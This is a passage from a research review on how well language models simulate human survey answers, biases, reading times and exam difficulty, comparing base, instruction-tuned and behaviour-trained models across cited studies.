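*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (2026) compares twelve models on 30 tests of people's attitudes and behaviour around online security and privacy. The models differed little overall, smaller ones often did better than larger ones, and newer ones were only modestly better than older ones. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, simulated attitudes best. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did not simulate students' test results more realistically than less capable models, and smaller or openly available models did best.

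A newer model can also be a worse simulator than older ones in the same family. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a test in which models received a real person's answers to some questionnaires and filled in other questionnaires as that person. The test measured whether the simulated answers were related to each other as people's are. Of three successive Llama releases, the newest did worst on two of three measures.

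These results don't directly contradict SimBench. Hu and colleagues tested models ranging from very weak to fairly strong, and a correlation is usually higher over a wide range than over a narrow one. Knowledge may matter a great deal in making a useless model passable, but much less in choosing between models that already have most of the knowledge a typical survey requires. The tests also cover different behaviour. Predicting students' wrong answers, for example, requires a model to answer without using knowledge it has.

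Improving a model's general ability may also be a slow way to give it the relevant knowledge. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of social science experiments, then compared it with leading general-purpose models on experiments Chiron had not seen. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by how much individual answers vary. Chiron's estimates were off by 0.22 on average, and those of the general-purpose models by between 1.25 and 3.90. The larger errors arise partly because simulated people tend to answer too much alike, and dividing by such a small variation greatly inflates any difference between groups.

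Chiron's advantage could mean that the other models lacked knowledge about how people vary. It could equally mean that they had learned this from their original training text but stopped reflecting it in their answers when developers turned them into assistants. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Chiron's extra training both supplied human data and rewarded it for reproducing the spread of human answers.

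## The view that knowledge gets in the way

A model may know a great deal about readers and still predict too little belief in the gum headline, because it also knows about gum. The argument that knowledge can harm a simulation runs as follows:

1. People make errors that follow patterns, so the errors do not cancel out across a large group.
2. An accurate simulation has to reproduce those errors.
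3. A model that knows the correct answer tends to give it, even when speaking for someone who would not know it.
4. Therefore, a model that learns more facts can become a worse simulator.

The claim that a simulation must reproduce people's errors needs no experiment, because testers score simulations against what people said. Researchers can test a single well-informed model to check whether it gives correct answers where people would make mistakes. The conclusion that more knowledge makes models worse at simulating people is harder to establish, because it requires comparing models that differ in knowledge and, ideally, in little else.

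### Simulated people who know when aluminium melts

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) coined "hyper-accuracy distortion" to describe simulated people answering factual questions more accurately than real people do. They found it while simulating a study of the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's typical guess to be close to the truth even when individual guesses are far off. In the original study, 52 people gave numerical answers to general-knowledge questions.

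Each prompt named a person, such as Ms. Huang, who could not look anything up and was supposed to guess if unsure. The model then filled in her answer. Combining 500 surnames with three titles gave 1,500 simulated people for each question. The table shows the median answer, with the interquartile range (the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking) in brackets. The model davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-003 is a later, instruction-tuned one.

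| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

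The human errors followed patterns. The median answer for Mars was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth, and the median for aluminium was 420 degrees too low. Most of the people simulated with text-davinci-003 gave exactly the right answer to every question, including five new ones that Aher and colleagues wrote. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also had a spread of zero on all ten questions.

The base model's answers varied much more, but it was not clearly the better simulator. Its median was closer to people's for aluminium and Mars and further away for the other three questions. Its answers about bones were spread three times as widely as people's. Knowing less did not make a model human-like either, since the smallest model's median answer was that an adult has 10 bones.

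Aher and colleagues suspected the training that turns a base model into a truthful assistant, because the distortion grew over successive versions of davinci. The version just before text-davinci-003 still gave a median of 366 days for Mars. OpenAI had not published how the versions differed, so their factual knowledge may also have differed. The experiment is good evidence that models give correct answers they have learned, but it can't show that extra facts made the simulation worse.

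Larger models did better in the paper's other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so a player who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. People often reject unfair offers anyway. The largest model in that experiment did the same, while the smaller ones accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

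Hyper-accuracy can also spoil fiction. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old called Alice who is thinking about a trip to the Moon. In the story, Alice remembers that the Moon is about 238,900 miles away, divides by 60 miles an hour to get 3,982 hours, and converts this to 166 days.

### Digital twins with too much knowledge

A surname gives a model almost no information about what a person knows. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) supplied far more in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. They made each twin by putting all of one person's answers into the prompt, about 128,000 characters of text. The answers covered 85 questions on cognitive abilities, so the model had evidence of how well each person reasoned.

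The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Each person's twin, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged about 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

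Two of the studies, one on fees and surcharges and one on online platforms, included questions with correct answers. The twins tended to answer all of these correctly, unlike the people. In the fees study, however, the twins came close to people's average view of how fair the fees were. Both types of question used the same people, model and prompts, so the type of question probably explains the difference. The twins did not match people on every opinion question, though, as their answers favoured government regulation of fees more than people's did.

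Peng and colleagues compare this to the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when they predict someone who knows less. They group it with signs of excessive rationality under the name "hyper-rationality". One sign was that the twins, unlike the real participants, did not show the attraction effect, in which people come to prefer an option after seeing a clearly inferior version of it. They also count the lack of a "compromise effect", a preference for middle options, as a failure. But the participants didn't show that effect either, so the twins were accurate on this point.

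Knowledge can also make a simulation too irrational. Participants were more likely to choose a green energy plan if it was the default, but a default did not affect their decisions about organ donation. The twins showed the opposite pattern, with no effect for energy and a strong one for organ donation. The organ donation question comes from a famous experiment that found a default effect, and Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of it. The model seems to have reproduced that result instead of predicting these participants' decisions.

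Peng and colleagues found four other distortions, which have less to do with facts:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- The twins relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of simulated people described only by demographics than to those of the real individuals.
- Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.
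- The twins were more trusting than people, of both other people and technology. For example, they objected less to hiring algorithms.

Excess knowledge is therefore only one of several problems, and the researchers did not measure how much of the total error it caused. The correlation between twins and people was higher for questions about cognition than for other topics. A model can overestimate what everybody knows and still be fairly good at ranking people by how much they know.

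### When a remembered fact removes a bias

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same dataset to test six models on 16 experiments about biases in judgement. In anchoring experiments, people see an arbitrary number before making an estimate, and their estimates move towards it. When asked to estimate how many countries Africa has, twins running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, and those running on Google's Gemma 4 did so in 99.3%. An anchor has little effect on an answer the model already knows. This is the most direct evidence that recalling a fact can displace a human error.

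Other results involve correct reasoning rather than a remembered fact. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise. Guessing red every time gives the most correct predictions, but many people guess red only about 70% of the time. In one such task, 30% of people chose the best strategy, while every model did. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, which psychologists attribute to a bias against causing harm by acting. For the five models with published figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused.

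Models still showed some biases. In the best-known example of the *conjunction fallacy*, people read a description of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. Many then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Models were more likely to reproduce this error. Zhang and Ma suggest that the description prompts a typical-sounding answer, whereas the question about Africa prompts recall of a fact.

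The number of biases that models reproduce doesn't fall steadily as models improve. Gemma 4 reproduced 5 of the 16 biases, Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each reproduced 6, and two versions of DeepSeek V3 each reproduced 7. The later DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. If better models were always less human-like, V4-Flash should have reproduced fewer biases than the V3 versions.

### Expecting people to choose rationally

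Many decisions don't depend on remembering a fact but still have an answer that is best by some standard. Suppose someone can take $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $100, or $50, so a person who wants the highest average payout should gamble. Many people would take the $40, but a model that assumes everyone maximizes expected value would predict that nobody would.

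*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' answers were closer to expected value than people's were, both when the models simulated people and when they predicted people's choices.

This could mean that the models worked out the better option and failed to ignore it, or that they had a mistaken idea of how people choose. Liu and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When the models used someone's choices to infer what that person wanted, their inferences correlated strongly with people's. People tend to assume that others act rationally, so a model that learned about human behaviour from human writing may have picked up the same assumption. If so, knowing more about how people really choose would improve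 its predictions.

Later studies mostly examined models' own choices, which are weaker evidence of how models predict other people's choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports choices broadly consistent with expected utility, a version of expected value that measures outcomes by how much they matter to the chooser instead of in money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) links deliberate reasoning to choices that maximize value and show little loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

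The effect of model size seems to depend on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. This fits a narrower version of the argument, that knowledge interferes mainly when a question has a correct answer.

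The St. Petersburg game is a case where models do not follow expected value. In one version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance of winning on toss k is 1/2ᵏ and the prize is 2ᵏ dollars, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

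The game's expected payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) reports that most models also make low bids. It warns that a model may only have learned that sensible answers to such questions are small numbers. If so, the match with human bids might disappear when a researcher changes the game.

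Two other studies raise similar doubts. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models learned about options by trying them, and their overall choices looked human, but they made those choices by giving too much weight to the most recent results. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that context shifts models' choices as a theory of human choice predicts, but that their sensitivity to price lacks the instability found in people. A simulator that matches people on average in one experiment may therefore fail to match them in another.

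### Why larger models predict reading times worse

Research on reading provides the best evidence that added knowledge can lower fidelity. It uses base models, so assistant training can't be the cause, and it compares models of different sizes trained on the same text.

People tend to read a word more slowly when they do not expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, which they calculate from a language model's predictions:

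surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Suppose a small model gives the name of a minor politician a probability of 1/1,024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. A large model that has seen many articles about the politician gives the name a probability of 1/4, which is a surprisal of 2 bits. If most readers have never heard of the politician, they will slow down at the name, so the small model's higher surprisal predicts their behaviour better.

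Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple features, such as a word's length and position in the sentence, and then measured how much surprisal improved the predictions. In all three families, surprisal from the smallest model improved the predictions most, and each larger model improved them less than the one before. With the larger models' surprisal, the predicted reading times were too short for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names.

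Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced the effect to rare words. They sorted the words in four sets of reading data into five groups by frequency and found that the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth. They also examined the Pythia language models, whose developers saved copies of each model during training. The fit to reading times improved until roughly step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had processed about two billion words and word fragments. It then got worse as the models, particularly the larger ones, learned to predict rare words.

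Earlier researchers, who used smaller or less capable models, found that better language models predicted reading times better. But the trend reverses when a model becomes much better than readers at guessing the next word.

### Leaked texts, brain scans and word counts

The large models might have memorized the test passages from their training data, which would make most of the words easy for them to predict. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training datasets for the passages from five reading studies and found little overlap. They then trained three new models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive words or word fragments with any passage. The larger models still fit worse in all five cases, so leakage doesn't create the effect, though deliberately training the models on the passages did exaggerate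 it. The new models had at most 162 million parameters, so this test does not rule out some exaggeration in much larger ones.

Brain scans show a similar pattern. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared 17 models on two sets of scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from people reading short passages. Surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity less well in both sets. The short-passage result was less secure because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged the scans across participants.

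Readers may also rely on simpler patterns than large models do. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) calculated surprisal from counts of short word sequences. Surprisal based on a word's own frequency, or on how often it follows the previous word, generally had the strongest correlations with reading times, and counts of longer sequences did worse. Pythia models also matched reading times best at around the stage of training when their predictions most resembled such counts. Michaelov and Levy point out that readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, which may be too little time to use everything they have read so far.

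If that is right, readers' lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. A reader might know the politician's name and still not have time to anticipate it.

Results from Chinese text complicate this further. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of eye-movement data. The table shows how much surprisal from three of the models, taken late in training, improved predictions of total reading time. Higher numbers mean more improvement, but they can be compared only within a row.

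| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model did best on the novel and worst on the encyclopedia-style passages, while a medium-sized model did best on the news reports. Genre alone probably doesn't explain this, because Oh and colleagues found that larger models did worse on English data that included an Agatha Christie novel.

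The Chinese results also show that word counts do not explain everything. During training, the largest model's predictions moved equally far from those of simple word counts for the novel and the news reports. Yet its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3% for the novel, compared with 24% for the news. Something about the reading material or the readers must also matter, but Zhu and colleagues could not identify it.

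### Does knowledge do the harm, or the failure to set it aside?

Someone who thinks knowledge helps can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion. A person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can still predict that many people will say Philadelphia. On this account, text-davinci-003 did badly because it failed to hold back what it knew, and the knowledge itself did no harm. The same reply applies to a model that plays a character with false beliefs, or one that predicts which exam questions students will find hard.

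Some of the evidence fits this reply. OpenAI's base model davinci gave varied answers about bones and aluminium, and it may have contained many of the facts that its successors stated consistently. It may equally have been uncertain about them, so its varied answers don't prove that it could leave out facts it contained. Lin and Schuler also cite studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better when researchers used the model's internal numbers instead of its surprisal. Larger models may therefore contain more of the relevant information even though their word predictions are less human-like. However, they also tend to produce more internal numbers, which gives a statistical model more material to fit.

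The reading studies are harder to explain as a failure to hold back knowledge, because nobody instructed the models to hold any back. Surprisal measures how improbable each word is under the model's own predictions, and researchers use it to estimate how unexpected the word is to readers. The results show that this estimate gets worse as models learn more, but not that those models would be worse at a task that asks them to predict people. A large model might do better if a researcher asked it how likely an ordinary reader would be to expect each word.

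Holding knowledge back would also solve only part of the problem. A model that avoids giving 660 as the melting point of aluminium still needs to know how people guess melting points in order to produce answers with a median of 240 and a spread of 532. Similarly, it needs to know that many people will fall back on 365 days for the length of a year on Mars. Without such knowledge, a model could replace a correct answer with an error that nobody makes.

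Zhang and Ma propose replacing real facts with fictional or newly learned ones, which could help to distinguish between the explanations. For example, a researcher could ask a model what people will guess for the melting point of an invented metal, then train the model on the "fact" that it melts at 412 degrees and ask again. The people have never heard the figure, so their guesses should stay the same. If the model's predictions moved towards 412, the added fact would have caused the error. If a clearer instruction then moved the predictions back, the model could have set the fact aside all along.

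The answer would affect which model a researcher should choose. If knowledge itself makes the simulation worse, a smaller or less trained model may simulate people better, as such models often do when predicting English reading times. If the problem is that the model fails to set its knowledge aside, the researcher could keep the more capable model and change the prompt or the training.

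## The view that training and question format matter more than knowledge

A chat assistant may contain good information about how many readers believe the gum headline and still answer as if nobody does. On the third view, this is the usual reason for poor simulations. Developers train the assistant to give one best answer, and researchers often question it in a format that hides its information about how other people would answer.

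### Why training for good answers narrows them

Suppose "Swallowed gum stays in the stomach for" appears often in the training text, and "seven years" follows it 55% of the time. A base model makes the smallest average prediction error by giving each continuation a probability close to how often it follows the phrase, so it learns to spread its probability across them.

Preference training works differently. Each answer gets a reward for how much people like it, and training makes high-reward answers more probable, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the result that this procedure aims for:

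tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives 55% to "accurate", 30% to "inaccurate" and 15% to "not sure" for the gum headline. If "inaccurate" earns a reward of 1, the other answers earn 0 and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the 30% by e², or about 7.4. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the shares become 19%, 76% and 5%. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the share for "inaccurate" to 96%.

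Hu and colleagues, who built SimBench, describe the contrast using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes with the order of the two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × ln(P(k) / Q(k))

Suppose 49% of people say that pineapple belongs on pizza, 49% say that it doesn't and 2% have no opinion. One model assigns each answer a probability of one third, while another assigns 96% to "yes" and 2% to each of the others.

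| Divergence | Even model | One-sided model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People first, KL(people‖model) | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Model first, KL(model‖people) | 0.68 | 0.58 |

When people's distribution comes first, the divergence is large if the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose, so the even model has the lower divergence. Putting the model's distribution first makes the divergence grow when the model gives probability to answers that few people choose. The one-sided model then has the lower divergence, although it gives almost no probability to the answer that half the public chooses. Text prediction minimizes the first kind of divergence, while preference training minimizes the second, measured against the reward-adjusted distribution instead of people's answers.

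The order matters only when a model can't match its target exactly, because a perfect match makes both divergences zero. The rewards narrow the answers even when the match is perfect, as in the gum example, because they change the target.

### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, using *normalized entropy*:

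H = −Σ P(k) × ln P(k) / ln n

Here n is the number of possible answers. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly. The entropy is 0.47 for a 90–10 split between two answers and 0.99 for a 55–45 split.

Tuning raised the simulation score S by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as people became more divided, and above an entropy of around 0.8, tuning lowered the score. For a two-answer question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but it describes averages over groups of questions, so the effect on any single question is much less predictable.

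The pattern doesn't prove that base models can predict how people's answers split, because a uniform guess also does well when the split is even. Overall, the largest Llama 3.1 base model in the test hardly did better than a uniform guess.

Averaged over all questions, tuning raised S by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to split this gain. The method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the entropy of the model's predictions. Tuning lowered entropy by about 0.11, and S rose by 15.6 points per unit of entropy, so the narrower predictions lowered S by 1.74 points. That leaves a direct gain of 6.46 points, which the researchers think comes from following instructions and personas better.

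These estimates adjust for differences between datasets, between model families and in how divided people were. They assume that nothing else affects both a model's entropy and its score, and that extra entropy affects the score equally on every question. The second assumption is doubtful, since spreading predictions should help when people disagree and hurt when they agree. The base models' predictions came from the probabilities of the answer letters, while the tuned models wrote out percentages, so the 6.46 points include any benefit of the different format.

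The published scores for OLMo 2, a family of open models, complicate the account further because they cover separate stages of training. Developers train the base model first on examples of good answers and then on preferences between answers.

| Parameters | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 |
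| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 |

Learning from example answers lowered all three models' scores, even though it is itself a form of text prediction. Preference training, the last step, lowered the score of only the smallest model, while the larger two recovered much or all of what they had lost. These results suggest that preference training did not cause most of the decline.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

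*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned models without changing how it collects their answers. The researchers assembled Psych-201, which succeeds the Psych-101 collection and contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people press a key to show whether a string such as "seaplane" or "westscheme" is an English word. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the key each person pressed.

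Base models did better in nearly every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small but growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Overconfidence can't be the only cause, because a model that only became more confident would keep the same top answers and match people's choices as often as before. The tuned models matched them less often.

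Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. They correlated each model's probabilities with people's choices, a measure that gives no credit for giving every decision the same probability. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It still won five times as often as the tuned model when both received identical plain text, so the question format did not cause the gap. When the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons and tuned models won 3.

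Tuned models did better in games with only one round, by 57 to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. In the bargaining game, tuned models predicted better in the first round, by 61 to 32, but base models predicted better afterwards, by 82 to 4. In one-round games, people's choices are fairly close to the game-theoretic equilibrium, and tuned models' predictions are closer to it than base models' are. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and respond to their opponent's record. Tuning therefore seems to push predictions towards textbook behaviour, which improves them only when people behave that way.

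### Three ways of asking

A researcher can ask a model to state percentages or to answer many times in character. Another method is to ask once and read the *answer probabilities*, the probability the model assigns to each answer as its next word or letter.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may produce very little variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test with travel destinations. A single request for a distribution yielded 34 or 35 destinations, while repeated requests to name one destination gave nearly the same answer each time.

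For general instruction-tuned models, stated percentages usually match groups' answers best. Every such model that Hu and colleagues tested both ways scored higher with stated percentages than with answer probabilities, which often scored far below zero. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found the same with three open models on the World Values Survey. People's answers had an average normalized entropy of 0.77. The models' stated percentages were somewhat flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, but their answer probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

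In that study, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the model's own most probable answer on 37% of questions, even though both came from a prompt to simulate the same group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu interpret the percentages as the model's knowledge of a group and the answer probabilities as its behaviour. This fits the third view well, but evenly spread percentages can also match people by luck. One model's percentages matched answers from Mongolia better than those from 64 of the other 65 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly.

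The best method also depends on whether the researcher wants to predict individuals or groups. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on ten open models, using surveys of political attitudes and votes in the United States and Germany. Making the model pick one of the listed options worked consistently well for individuals. For groups, getting percentages for each simulated person and averaging them usually worked better. Compared with single choices, this lowered the total variation distance by about 0.05 for the 2016 US election and 0.11 for the 2017 German one, but it was slightly worse for a set of questions about social change. Unrestricted answer probabilities did very badly on the German elections, with distances 0.36 and 0.61 higher than single choices.

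One weakness of answer probabilities is that models favour certain letters and positions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time, but only 54% when symbols replaced the letters. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a test on questions from a US census survey. Many models' answers became more evenly spread once the researchers shuffled the options, so the models' apparent opinions were partly a preference for certain positions.

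Answer probabilities can still be useful for ranking people. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) tested a model trained on shopping data on 2,000 customers, 19.9% of whom had used a coupon. The probability the model assigned to "yes" averaged 75.9%, while the likelihoods it wrote as numbers averaged 22.2%. Both ranked the customers about equally well. When one customer had used the coupon and another hadn't, the probabilities ranked the coupon user higher about 70% of the time and the written numbers 69%. A shop could have used either method to choose whom to target, but only the written numbers to forecast how many coupons it would have to honour.

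Models trained on human behaviour may need a different question format from general assistants. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *BehaviorBench*, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. General models tended to do better when asked to state the distribution of people's answers than when asked to answer repeatedly in character. The reverse held for models trained on behavioural data. One of these, Centaur, came second when it simulated people one at a time and last when it had to state the distribution.

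A model's stated percentages also don't show how answers to different questions are related. If it estimates that 40% of people favour lower taxes and 40% favour stricter immigration rules, these may or may not be the same people. A researcher who needs such links has to simulate whole respondents. Even then, generating each respondent's answers separately would lose any link that the respondent's profile doesn't explain.

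### Whether longer reasoning helps

More time to reason made little difference to the SimBench scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, although it might help a model use information that a quick answer leaves out. A prompt to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.55 to 33.11 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. Ahnert and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning.

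Kinzinger and Hartmann's results are more favourable to reasoning. They built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they held back. Reasoning hardly changed how close the twins' answers were to people's, but it ranked people more accurately from low to high scores and made the spread of answers more realistic. It also took between 3 and 21 times as long per answer.

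Kraisingkorn and colleagues offer some evidence on why reasoning can make predictions worse. In 12 of 13 comparisons, models ranked customers less accurately when they wrote an explanation before answering. For one model trained to explain itself, the correlation between its predictions and customers' past use of coupons fell from 0.72 to 0.31. The explanations mostly left out this history, the best predictor available, and gave plausible stories about prices instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost much less accuracy when it explained first.

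The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the built-in thinking mode gave Qwen3 models little or no advantage in predicting what users of a short-video platform would do. They then trained a small Qwen3 model on 9,881 examples of reasoning about a user's profile, recent behaviour and likely interest in the content, and its average score rose by 34%. Some of that gain may come from learning about the platform's users, because the examples described real people's behaviour there. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally do no better than ordinary models at the related task of inferring what others believe, although moderate amounts of reasoning help.

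### Training a model on psychology experiments

Centaur is a test of whether a different kind of tuning would make models better simulators. Its developers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They also made an 8-billion-parameter version called Minitaur. The table shows the SimBench scores.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
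| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 4.12 | 1.21 |
| General instruction tuning | −0.15 | 16.56 |
| Training on psychology experiments | 14.50 | 8.54 |

At the larger size, general tuning improved the model about twice as much as training on the psychology experiments did. At the smaller size, only training on the experiments helped, and Minitaur beat the much larger Centaur. General tuning did best on questions where people agreed, while Centaur, like a base model, did better the more people disagreed.

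The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods. Hu and colleagues used answer probabilities for Centaur but stated percentages for the instruction-tuned model, and much of SimBench is opinion surveys, which differ from the experiments in Psych-101. On new experiments from Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted individual choices better than it had before its extra training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Further training to match human choices can therefore make a model more human-like.

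### Errors that a better question may not remove

Most of the evidence for asking models to state percentages comes from opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Predicting belief in the gum headline could be harder. The closest questions in SimBench are about conspiracy theories, and on those even the best models, which all stated percentages, often did worse than a uniform guess.

However, knowledge may not be the cause. The same models did equally badly at predicting agreement with manipulative attitudes and ratings of jokes, which have no factual answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models against objectionable views makes it harder for them to simulate people who hold those views. The effect is not universal, since GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

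Larger base models predict English reading times less well than smaller ones. This is a more serious problem for the third view, because neither preference training nor question wording can explain it.

Undoing the effects of tuning would also recover only the base model's probabilities, which reflect what people write. Many people who write about swallowed gum are debunking the myth that it stays in the stomach for seven years. If only 30% of the relevant text treated the myth as true, a base model that had learned this perfectly would still be 25 points below the 55% of readers who believe it.

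## Do models that solve exam questions know which ones people find hard?

Exams test the three views more cleanly than most surveys do, because every question has a correct answer and exam boards record how many candidates got it wrong. A researcher can therefore score a model on how many questions it solves and on how well it predicts which of the same questions people get wrong. Test makers care about the second score because they normally have to try out each new question on hundreds of people.

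Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared 21 models on four sets of questions. The medical set has 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the licensing exam for American doctors, each answered by more than 300 medical students. Another set has 793 Cambridge questions on English reading. The other two come from the SAT, an American college admission test, with 1,338 questions on reading and writing and 1,385 on mathematics. The SAT sets only label each question easy, medium or hard, so they give a coarser measure of difficulty.

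### Rating difficulty and experiencing it

Li and colleagues first asked each model to rate how hard students would find a question, and supplied the correct answer so that the model didn't have to solve it. They scored the ratings with *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings. If no questions tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. Suppose that 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of students fail four questions, and a model predicts 5, 15, 10 and 20 percent. The model swaps the order of the middle two questions, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The score is high even though the model predicts far too few failures, because ρ depends only on the order of the questions.

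The researchers then hid the answers and had the models sit the exams themselves. To turn the results into a difficulty for each question, they used the *Rasch model*, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

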